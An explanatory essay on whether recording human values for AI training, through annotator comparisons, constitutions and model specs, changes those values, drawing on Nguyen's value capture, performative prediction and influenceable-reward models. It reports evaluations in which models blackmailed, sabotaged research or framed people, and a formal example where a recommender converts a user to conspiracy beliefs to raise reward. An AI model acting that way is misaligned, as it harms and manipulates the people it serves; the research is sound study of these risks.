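# Does specifying human values for AI change the values themselves?

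## How human values become training data, and what would count as changing them

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people want and value. These systems learn from data, so their developers must first put those values into a form that a system can train on, such as a choice between two answers, a score, a rule or a page of written principles. This step is called value specification. A familiar worry is that the resulting record will be too crude or true of only some people. Another is that recording people's values, or using the record, might change the values themselves. Such a change would be a reflexive effect, and it would matter for alignment because developers would be trying to match values that their own work was changing. Historians and sociologists have studied similar effects of censuses, rankings and performance targets,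 but the question is newer for AI.

### From one comparison to a trained model

An annotator, whom a company pays to judge a model's outputs, reads a user's message and two answers to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contains a suitable example. The user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Answer A calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one quick practice run and recommends rest. Answer B tells the user to go through the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. If the annotator clicks on A, the click does not record whether she preferred it for its warmth, its practical detail or just its greater length.

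Her click is one data point in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human judgments scores highly. OpenAI established the standard method with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Engineers start with a language model that only continues text and train it to answer questions by giving it examples of good answers. Next they collect comparisons like the one above and use them to train the predictor, called a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for each answer. In the last stage, which doesn't involve the annotator, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

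To fit the reward model, engineers need an assumption about how a person's values produce a click. This assumption is the preference model. The usual choice, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a hidden score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. Fitting then works by penalty: for each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With A one point ahead, her click on A costs 0.31, and a click on B would have cost 1.31. The engineers adjust the reward model until the average penalty over all the comparisons is as low as they can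 get it.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The scores rank answers against each other without measuring whether any of them is good. They also reflect whatever influenced the annotators on the prompts they saw, including answer length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Many different scoring rules fit the annotators' choices equally well but differ on answers outside the range that people compared.

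The formula assumes that each person has a score for the fitting to recover, a large assumption that the field seldom examines. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most do not define values. The papers use preferences as a stand-in, which the reviewers think risks reducing complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, conclude from earlier studies that annotators' judgments are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. The wording of a survey question can change the answer.

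### Written principles as training material

Developers can also write down what they want. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published what it calls a constitution. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a piece in the California Law Review, it is 79 pages long, whereas the 2023 version was a much shorter set of principles from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, say that they generally prefer to cultivate judgment and keep strict rules for cases where, for instance, errors would be very serious. They worry that training Claude on a bad rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations even where that does not serve the person, might teach it more generally to care more about protecting itself from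 blame than about the person.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target for training and evaluation, usually set zero to three months ahead of what the company's models already do. OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers, while Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude.

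Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they made one such dataset. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent users who wanted advice on an ethical dilemma. They told Claude to follow the constitution when drafting a reply. Claude then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

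The researchers trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about three million tokens (word fragments) of these advice conversations. They tested it on fictional scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases before the training and about 1% after it. When the researchers left out the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Training instead on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave lowered the rate only to 15%. In a separate experiment, they trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who live up to it, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

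These findings are about models and are not direct evidence about people, but they do show where human influence now enters. When a model expands a few paragraphs of a company document into millions of words, training on that text can shift behaviour that thousands of plain good examples barely changed. Ahmed and colleagues warn that as developers replace human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges, people may lose ways of contesting the values that go in. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, make a related complaint that companies choose the principles with too little public input or scrutiny.

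Written specifications have not replaced annotators' judgments, however. Kolt and colleagues describe common practice as a mixture in which humans and AI systems both judge outputs against specifications that developers usually write. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, crowd workers still do "preference selection", the company's term for work like that of the annotator choosing between two answers.

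### Whose values might change

Annotators have the closest contact with the record of human values. They may judge the same kind of text for hours, under guidelines that someone else wrote. If recording values changes them through repetition alone, the change should appear first in annotators, although they are a small group and may not feel very attached to the work.

Companies also consult people about the principles themselves. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious topics, explained the rankings, and both scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec and adopted some of them. The participants spent far less time on the task than a working annotator would, but they had to explain their choices, and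 finding reasons for a view may change it. OpenAI concedes that its method does not capture how principles shift over time. It also did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

Users are by far the largest of the groups discussed so far. Most never see a comparison screen or a constitution; they only use the resulting model. If annotators favoured reassurance, the model reassures a nervous speaker and everyone else who asks, day after day. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful".

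The last group is the people whom AI-run institutions judge, such as a job applicant whose letter a model screens or a claimant whose file a model sorts. They may never use a chatbot themselves. Askell and colleagues distinguish people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from third parties, whose interests it should consider. An applicant would normally be a third party. She has no say in the criteria but has a strong reason to become the sort of candidate who scores well.

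Because the groups encounter the record in different ways, evidence about one group applies poorly to another. If annotators' values shift after a month of labelling, that is no reason to expect the same of someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

### Three levels of change and three tests

Suppose the annotator's guidelines tell her to favour supportive answers, and after a month she picks the warm answer more often than she used to. Her answers have changed, which is a change of expression. If she also begins to write gentler emails to her colleagues, her behaviour has changed. Her values have changed only if she has come to care more about comfort and less about frankness. One form of this is value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for when an outside, simplified statement of a value comes to dominate a person's reasoning.

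People's stated preferences can change while their underlying values stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence how people turn a game's points system into preferences between stretches of driving, without altering the points system itself. In their example, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains fifty for reaching the goal. Researchers can specify a game's values in advance and keep them fixed, but nobody can do that with a person's attachment to honesty, so a shift in answers is weak evidence of a shift in values.

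Three tests help to tell a change of value from the other two. The first is whether the change outlasts the incentive. The annotator would pass if she still favoured warmth six months after leaving the job that paid her to do so. This test rules out simple compliance, but habits also pass it, at least for a while, as when people who have moved house keep reaching for the old light switch.

A second test is whether the change appears in new settings. Engineers test their models the same way. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios very similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. They took this as a sign that the training had fixed only a symptom. For the annotator, the new setting might be talking to her children or choosing a doctor.

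The third test is whether she acts on the changed value when nobody is scoring her, preferably when she has to give something up to do so. This test is the most informative of the three and the hardest to carry out, because a researcher has to observe her, and she may act differently when observed.

Passing all three tests still does not establish that the annotator's values have changed. She may offer reassurance more often because she has learned that it calms nervous people, whom she always wanted to help. In that case, her beliefs have changed but not her values. There may also be no earlier value to compare with. People sometimes form a preference only while answering the question, which psychologists call a constructed preference. The recording has then either created a value or produced only an answer.

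A change in values can be real without being good. An annotator who reads hundreds of messages from frightened strangers may come to care more about such people, and most of us would call that growth. Another may lose all patience with answers that contain bad news. Both changes could pass the three tests, so judging between them requires a further standard, such as whether the person would endorse the change after learning how it came about. Old values don't automatically deserve protection either, since some are cruel or were never the person's own idea.

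### Goodhart's law, gaming and misreading

The reflexive effect is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy tends to fail once someone optimises it, but that failure does not require anyone's values to change. RLHF is vulnerable to Goodhart's law because, as Lambert writes, its reward signal is "at best a proxy objective". He lists length bias among the method's known problems. Suppose annotators chose longer answers because they were more helpful. The reward model may then score length itself, and further training produces padding. The annotators can recognise the padding as a failure because they still value helpfulness.

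Gaming also leaves values unchanged. A job applicant who knowingly fills her letter with phrases that a screening model rates highly has raised her score without changing what she cares about. After ten years of writing such letters, though, she may have begun to think in those phrases, and she would then no longer be just gaming the model. Looking at her letters at a single point in time could not show when that change happened.

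An AI can also get a person's values wrong when they haven't changed. In the driving game, one stretch of driving may earn more total points while another contains better decisions. If a person prefers the better decisions but the algorithm treats her choices as comparisons of total points, it will infer the wrong values from honest answers. The remedy is a more accurate preference model or, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, an interface that brings people's answers into line with the model in use.

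When a proxy fails, a score is gamed or a preference is misread, people's actual values remain available as a check, and a better measurement would expose the error. A reflexive effect can remove that check. If people come to value whatever the record contains, the record becomes more accurate without anyone having improved it. In OpenAI's consultation, participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. This is probably because the document captures much of what people already thought, since in 2025 it was barely a year old and had had little time to influence them. But people who had grown used to chatbots trained toward the document would also produce a high figure, and this explanation will become harder to rule out as the years pass. A single round of rankings cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require measuring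 the same people before and after they used such chatbots, or comparing users with people who had no contact with them.

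## Philosophical arguments that writing values down changes them

Philosophers have described several ways in which an explicit version of a value, such as a score or a written rule, might change the person who holds it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) illustrates the best known of these with a relative who toured Europe with two old friends and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps, unlike friendship, came with a clear number.

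### Value capture

Nguyen sets three conditions for value capture. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified, standardised or numerical. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. Groups can meet these conditions too. He cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, yet governments became intent on improving their rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

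The conditions exclude controlled use of a proxy. Someone may aim at a daily step count but pause after a few months to ask whether she feels less clumsy and more capable, and change the target if she doesn't. She still judges the target by her fuller idea of health, so this is not capture. A future immigration activist also isn't captured if she considers a law school's rank alongside how well it would teach her the work. An observer would find the distinction hard to draw, because a captured walker and one using a proxy behave the same way on most days. Their behavior differs when the steps stop serving their health, for instance when their knees start to hurt. Nguyen also thinks many cases of capture begin as innocent proxies. People have told him that they put on a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

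Capture can replace a whole value, as when someone enters a career for joy but ends up caring only about the money, and then describes her values differently. In what he calls application capture, a person describes her values as she always did but now uses an outside measure to judge whether she has lived up to them. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge each article by its citations and write the next one accordingly. Surveys of what people say they value would therefore not detect application capture.

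People can use a measure at work without adopting it as a personal value, but Nguyen suggests several reasons why they adopt it anyway. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they can process easily, and numbers are easy to process. Clear goals are also pleasant, because a score shows people how well they are doing, as in a game, and ordinary life seldom does. A shared measure also makes it easy to justify oneself to others. Most colleagues understand a citation count at once, while a love of an odd old comedy can be impossible to explain.

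Of the people AI alignment affects, annotators fit this account best, because the guidelines they work from are an explicit version of a value. An annotator who began to judge her conversations with friends by those guidelines would be a clear case of value capture. A chatbot might also change what its users care about, but it would have to do so in some other way, because users see only its answers, not the guidelines.

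### The tailoring argument

Nguyen treats whether value capture occurs as an empirical question and relies on other people's research to show that it does, chiefly a sociological study of law school rankings. His own argument is about why value capture is harmful, and it depends on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn what to value partly by trial.

1. The values that guide daily life are specific, such as a runner's wish for a better marathon time. They are not general ideas like happiness.
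2. People cannot deduce these specific values from a general idea of the good. They try one out, and their experience of living by it, whether interest or boredom, enjoyment or dread, shows them how well it suits them. This is Millgram's contribution.
3. A person's life tends to go better when she can adjust her values in response to that experience.
4. Large institutions need measures that many employees can apply in the same way and that distant administrators can add up and compare. Such measures leave out whatever depends on personal context, and individuals cannot alter them.
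5. A captured person adopts a measure of this kind as it stands.
6. Her values will therefore tend to suit her less well than values that she had adjusted for herself.

His own exercise policy illustrates the step about institutions. He can tell himself to exercise each day until he gets a certain warm, cheerful feeling, because he recognises the feeling. No institution could make that a rule and expect its staff to apply it consistently.

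Nguyen illustrates Millgram's idea with rock climbing. Climbers grade routes on an agreed scale of difficulty, and most beginners try to move up it. When Nguyen did this, he was miserable and dreaded his climbing days. He then began to look for elegant routes and to climb them as delicately as he could, and he came home restored and happy.

The story supports the claim about experience, but it also exposes a gap in the argument. The difficulty scale is a standardised measure that no single climber can change. The climber adopted it, felt bad and gave it up, which is how Millgram says people learn. If captured people can notice a bad fit and leave, capture may be only a stage in trying out a value. The argument needs to explain why they would fail to notice, or would notice and stay. One possible reason is that leaving puts people at a disadvantage when everyone else still uses the measure,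 as it would a young academic who ignored citations. Another is that the measure affects what people notice, an idea Nguyen develops separately as value collapse.

### Social sources, consent and useful oversimplification

Nguyen accepts that values usually begin with parents, friends and teachers, and objects only to taking over a value unchanged. When a friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, for example, he used her guidance to get started and then worked out what moved him in the music. But how far a person can adjust a value is a matter of degree, and a strict religious upbringing may allow less adjustment than a Fitbit, which its owner can stop wearing. If values do harm because they resist adjustment, the criticism applies to some very old sources of value as much as to any modern metric.

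A second objection is that many people consent to capture. They buy a Fitbit because they expect to start caring about their step count and so walk more. Nguyen compares this to clicking "accept" on a phone's licence agreement, where the owner consents to the whole package but has no say over its details. Choosing a value doesn't make it fit the person any better, though adopting it may still be a good choice if the alternative was never to exercise at all. Nguyen accepts this and says that capture is not always wrong. He thinks it gives up fine tuning for efficiency, and that people notice the benefits more readily than the losses.

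Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, goes further and argues that an oversimplified value can improve a life because it is oversimplified. He imagines someone who enjoys wine and is at high risk of alcoholism. On each occasion the drink is worth having, since the pleasure is real and the added risk is tiny. But the risks accumulate. If every drink carried, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a ruinous addiction, the chance over a thousand drinks would be

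$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. A person who judges each occasion accurately may therefore come to ruin, while one who believes that she must never drink will be safe. Ridge distinguishes values that are wrong because they are inaccurate from values that are wrong because they make a person's life go worse. "Never drink" is inaccurate, but it makes her life go better. He thinks that sobriety apps, one of which awards a chip at every milestone, can help to instil such a belief.

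Ridge was responding to Nguyen's earlier work on games, and Ridge's case of the drinker is compatible with the later paper, which discusses trade-offs. But the case weakens the claim that lives go better when people adjust their values to experience, because the drinker feels good after each glass and the harm comes later. Experience is a better guide in matters such as exercise or music, where a poor fit soon feels bad, so the tailoring argument is most convincing there.

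### Autonomy and *The Score*

Value capture might also be bad because it takes away a person's control over her own values, whether or not the new ones suit her. In the abstract of a talk also called *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2021) wrote that people who internalise metrics damage their own autonomy. By 2024, this was the argument he was most undecided about. He explained in a note that he had given up an earlier version after reading feminist philosophers who criticise idealised pictures of the self-sufficient person.

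Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, largely keeps his earlier idea of value capture. The definition that Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes from a podcast interview has the same three parts. But his subject has broadened. He told the interviewer for Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* that he set out to explain the effects of algorithms and gamification over 20 years and came to see them as the latest step in a 400-year spread of bureaucracy.

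The book also makes an argument related to the autonomy argument. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from it, Nguyen calls value capture "the new bad faith", using the existentialists' term for pretending to have no choice. He argues that metrics make this pretence easy by hiding choices that somebody has already made. For example, a 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued each visitor's recreation at 12.5 cents a day, and the arithmetic around that figure made it look like a fact. In other cases, people replace what they care about with something measurable, as when they treat losing weight as the meaning of health.

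This version only requires people to recognise that they are choosing, not to invent their values, so it avoids much of the difficulty about social sources. But it doesn't apply to everyone who is captured. For example, someone who buys a Fitbit because she knows it will push her isn't pretending to have no choice.

The excerpt also describes how a scoring system could affect people who never see a score. Professional tasters rate wine on a hundred-point scale without food, because food would make their judgments vary. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers now make big, fruity wines that do well in tastings but change little with food. Nguyen thinks a person who grew up with these wines might never learn how much wine can change with each bite. A chatbot user is more like this drinker than like a Fitbit wearer, because she too encounters the products of a scoring system and not the scores.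 The excerpt gives no data on drinkers' tastes, so the example shows only how such an effect might work.

### Value collapse

Value collapse could explain why captured people fail to notice that a value suits them badly. Nguyen's *Value Collapse* begins from the observation that values influence what people look at and how carefully. A very explicit value sharply separates what counts from what doesn't, so people give less attention to whatever doesn't count, including experiences that might have shown them that something was missing. A student who works only for her grade average may not notice that one of her subjects has begun to fascinate her. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's notice for one of Nguyen's lectures, also titled *Value Collapse*, describes the result as closed-mindedness towards value.

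Unlike value capture, collapse does not require an outside source. One of his examples is the mission statement, which an organisation usually writes for itself, and a person who wrote a precise list of her own priorities could be affected in the same way. Collapse is therefore the closest of his ideas to the claim that writing values down changes them.

But putting values into words can also improve them. A vague commitment to fairness is hard to criticise, but people can test a precise statement of it against cases and perhaps reject it. Nguyen discusses an example from improvised comedy, the rule "Yes, and...", which tells performers to accept whatever a partner suggests and build on it. Although the rule is explicit, comedians kept refining it through trial and error over many performances, and Nguyen says it works extremely well on stage. This suggests that making a value explicit does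 less harm when people keep checking the statement against experience and have the power to change it.

### When a change of values is legitimate

Nora Ammann applies the idea of collapse to AI in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are acceptable and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly influence these changes. Alignment then has to keep AI systems from changing people's values illegitimately and from blocking legitimate change.

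Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how far the person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Judging the new values themselves is awkward, since the judge would have to use either the old values or the new ones. She imagines three people who end up with the same love of jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, spends weeks listening, and could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley watches a stream of videos selected by a recommendation algorithm. Daniel directed his change, Elsa did not direct hers, and Finley falls somewhere in between.

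Ammann uses value collapse to explain what blocks legitimate change in values. People need to notice and correct mistakes in their values, and explicit statements tend to weaken that ability by narrowing attention. Her example is a firm that hands its job applications to an AI system. A human reader may realise halfway through the pile that the firm wants something that isn't on its list of criteria. A system that scores applications against the list will miss it, and more reliably than a person would. The example fits a fixed scoring program better than a current language model, which a firm can ask to point out promising candidates who fail the criteria. Ammann acknowledges that explicit values don't always narrow attention, and that people might combine them with better ways of catching errors.

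If she is right, recording values could do harm by keeping them from changing. Researchers who measured people's values before and after they used an AI system would then find no change and might conclude that the system had done no harm. To detect the effect, they would need to compare these users with similar people who had not used the system and whose values had changed.

One commenter objected to her test of legitimacy on the grounds that some welcome changes leave no room to turn back halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann replied that her standard would forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but that giving it up risked much worse. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* argues that AI systems can change people's values without their noticing and so alienate them from their own identity. It also reports a broader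 objection from Aboodi (2025), that such shifts are not a problem in themselves, though they may be one when they result from manipulation, and that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. On that view, Finley's case would depend on whether the algorithm manipulated Finley, and the degree of self-direction would not matter separately.

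### Does every restatement reshape a value?

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong has defended the much stronger thesis that any restatement of human values changes them, no matter who makes it or how accurate it is. If this is true, even a perfectly aligned model would change the values its developers had worked to match.

The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that concepts get their content from how a community uses them. Someone who applies the word "theft" to a parent stealing food for a starving family slightly alters what the community understands by theft, and so what it condemns. An AI system that classifies an act as theft is also using the concept. The contributor adds the case of Gail, who likes archery and ukulele covers of video-game music. An ideal recommendation system learns exactly what she enjoys and suggests suitable videos. Three months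 later, she is obsessed with archery and finds the ukulele irritating. The system can now either stick to her original interests and make poor suggestions, or follow changes that it helped to cause. The contributor says that random videos or a friend's suggestions would have changed Gail too.

That concession undermines the thesis as an objection to value specification in particular. If a friend's remark changes values just as surely as an AI system does, the thesis gives no reason to worry more about the system. The thesis would also hold if the changes were too small for anyone to notice. The theft example is weak too, because it shows people applying a word differently, which they can do without changing what they care about. The parent's neighbours, for example, may always have thought that hunger was an excuse.

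The contributor does argue that AI is different, because people treat a model's output as the word of the institution that uses it and associate it with science, and because the institution can spread it widely. The way developers build models suggests other differences. A friend's view of honesty is one among many and may change after an objection, whereas a company's specification influences the answers a model gives to millions of people, few of whom can get the text amended. These are differences of degree, and none of them follows from the claim that all restatement changes values. Each needs evidence, such as how far people defer to a model and how much its answers vary from person to person. A more defensible thesis would be that restating values can change them, and is more likely to do so when many people receive the same version, trust it and cannot revise it.

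### Can people's values shape the measure?

Nguyen doubts that letting people help write the specification would fully solve the problem, even if their lack of control is part of it. He took part in a campaign to protect the humanities departments at his university, and in a lightly fictionalised account he describes how the group settled on two goals: 5% more faculty positions and, over the longer term, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to push for creative work as well, but the group had no way to track creativity over years of changing representatives. He calls this process value swamping. People help to specify a shared value, large-scale cooperation strips out whatever is hard to communicate, and the result comes to dominate their own reasoning. OpenAI's consultation faced the same pressure because participants' views had to end up as edits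 to one document, although prose can preserve more nuance than a target can. Nguyen proposes "value federalism", under which people would pursue goals such as vaccination through shared targets and leave music or family life to smaller groups and individuals.

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) raises a more basic difficulty about aligning scientific measures, rather than AI, with the values of the people they affect. Some philosophers hold that a measure of something like well-being is legitimate if those people's values guide the choices that the evidence leaves open. In one project, staff and beneficiaries of a UK charity helped to define well-being and choose the questions. Ohnesorge objects that this approach assumes scientists can reach a successful quantity by many routes, one for each group's values, and that nobody has shown this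 to be true.

By his standard, scientists have quantified something only when they have good grounds for treating differences on the scale as real amounts, as they do with degrees of temperature. His test case is the size of earthquakes. The early Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels of intensity, with criteria that ranged from instrument readings to "general panic". Residents sent in reports, and the resulting maps showed where the ground shook worst, which was what they needed to know. But nobody had grounds for thinking the steps between levels were equal, and the signs for a given level did not always occur together.

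In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale that gives each earthquake a single magnitude:

$$M = \log_{10}\frac{A}{A_0(d)}$$

Here *A* is the largest swing a seismograph records at distance *d* from the epicentre, and *A*₀(*d*) is the swing a standard shock would produce at that distance. A swing ten times as large adds one point. A later scale measures the earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped multiplied by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. This scale gives consistent results across regions, and differences on it have a clear physical meaning. But "size" now referred to events at the earthquake's source, and the new figures were of little use to residents who wanted to know which places were dangerous.

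Ohnesorge draws a dilemma from this history. If scientists should fit their measures to people's values, if quantifying something means redefining it, and if the redefined concept frequently cannot serve the values that the old one served, then scientists should frequently not quantify at all. He does not endorse that conclusion, but argues that anyone who wants to quantify must give up the demand that measures fit people's values and find another source of legitimacy that still serves people's interests in the medium or long term.

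One successful case is weak evidence for a claim about what happens frequently. The dilemma also doesn't apply directly to a written constitution, which measures nothing. It does apply to reward models, because the usual preference model treats differences between scores as meaningful. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is one point, and its formula predicts that they will choose A over C about 88% of the time. Developers can check whether people's choices follow that pattern. Where they don't, developers can change the formula, accept a rough ranking that is good enough for training, or try to bring people's judgments into line with the formula, which is the only one of these options that risks a reflexive effect.

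Redefining the size of an earthquake does not seem to have changed what people cared about. Decades of official magnitudes had changed what scientists meant by size, but people still needed to know how badly the ground would shake where they lived. Seismologists in the twenty-first century had to revive intensity scales based on residents' reports to make progress in reducing earthquake risk.

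## Formal models in which the measured values respond to the measurement

If restating people's values changes them only under certain conditions, a mathematical model is a good way to look for those conditions. A researcher assumes a rule for how people respond to a record of their behaviour or preferences, then works out what happens when a system keeps learning from that record. The simplest such models deal with forecasts rather than values.

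### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges her a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome they predict. Engineers normally fit a model to a population that the model's predictions don't change. When predictions are performative, each new round of data comes from people who have already responded to the previous model.

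One of their examples is a coin whose bias shifts toward the forecast. In a hypothetical version with people, 70% of a group choose option A when the forecast gives even odds, and each point the forecast rises above 50% adds a fifth of a point to that share. Engineers who see this result forecast 70%, and 74% then choose A. They retrain and forecast 74%, and the share rises to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it.

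In the paper's notation, *μ* is the group's own lean above one half (here 0.2) and *ε* is the strength of its response to the forecast (also 0.2). Retraining settles at the stable forecast, which differs from the forecast with the lowest average squared error:

$$\text{stable} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.75 \qquad \text{lowest error} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon} \approx 0.83$$

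Engineers who simply retrain will stop at a forecast of 75%. A forecast of 83% would be an exaggeration, since only about 77% of the group would then choose A. Its average error would still be lower than at 75%, because it makes the group more uniform and so easier to predict. An optimiser that accounts for people's response to the forecast therefore does better by overstating how they already lean.

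Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the error measure is suitably curved and a small change in the model produces only a small change in people's behaviour. Without those conditions, it may never settle. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, however the predictions influence the data, but that they are often undesirable. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a system has left people unchanged, and so is the 80% agreement in OpenAI's consultation.

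*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes predictions as performative whenever they concern people. That is too broad, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. A performative prediction may also change people's behaviour without changing their values. The borrower who defaults under a high interest rate cares about the same things as before.

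### A decision process in which preferences change

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a case like this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to show that standard training methods don't settle which request the assistant should follow, because they assume a person's preferences are fixed and Alice's have changed.

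Engineers usually describe a task for an AI system as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives the step a score. Training adjusts the system to collect the highest total. Carroll and colleagues add the person to this description, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

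$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions, as before. Each *θ* in the set Θ is a cognitive state, meaning anything about the person that affects how they would evaluate an action. The transition function *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) now gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. The reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores an action as someone in state *θ* would evaluate it. One action can therefore have several scores, and the developer has to decide which of them to use.

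Their main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. After a step of conspiracy content he is a believer, and after a step without it he is a sceptic. The paper's appendix gives these scores:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Scored by Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

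Bob starts as a sceptic. Suppose the developer scores each step by what Bob prefers at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. This seems respectful, and it is roughly what a recommendation system does when it trains on clicks, since each click reflects what the user prefers that day. Leaving Bob alone scores 10 a step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at first, because he is still a sceptic, and then 100 a step once he believes them.

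| Steps | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over *n* steps the total is 10*n* if Bob is not converted and 100*n* − 200 if he is, so converting him gives the higher total from the third step onwards. An optimiser with a long enough horizon will therefore accept the early loss and convert him, even if nobody put his conversion into the objective.

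An influence incentive is a feature of a training objective that rewards an AI for changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates this incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the person's evaluations develop differently from how they would have if the system did nothing. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so the system need not represent the change as a goal. They also analyse cases with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. They prove that in all such cases, real-time reward favours the change over any sufficiently long horizon if the average long-run score after it is higher than the best available without it.

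Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, since the system does best over one or two steps by leaving him alone. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and disappoints people later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason, but no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

If a point means the same to the believer as to the sceptic, a defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob is better off converted, because 800 is more than 100. Carroll and colleagues construct a case that casts doubt on that assumption. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximising real-time reward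 therefore overrides this shared preference, only because the influenced self scores both options higher.

Developers might instead freeze a person's initial preferences and score everything by them. This works well for Bob the sceptic. But if the developer records him as a believer, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever, and to convert him again if he drifts back to scepticism. Retraining on fresh data may not help, because a believer will state the same preference again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

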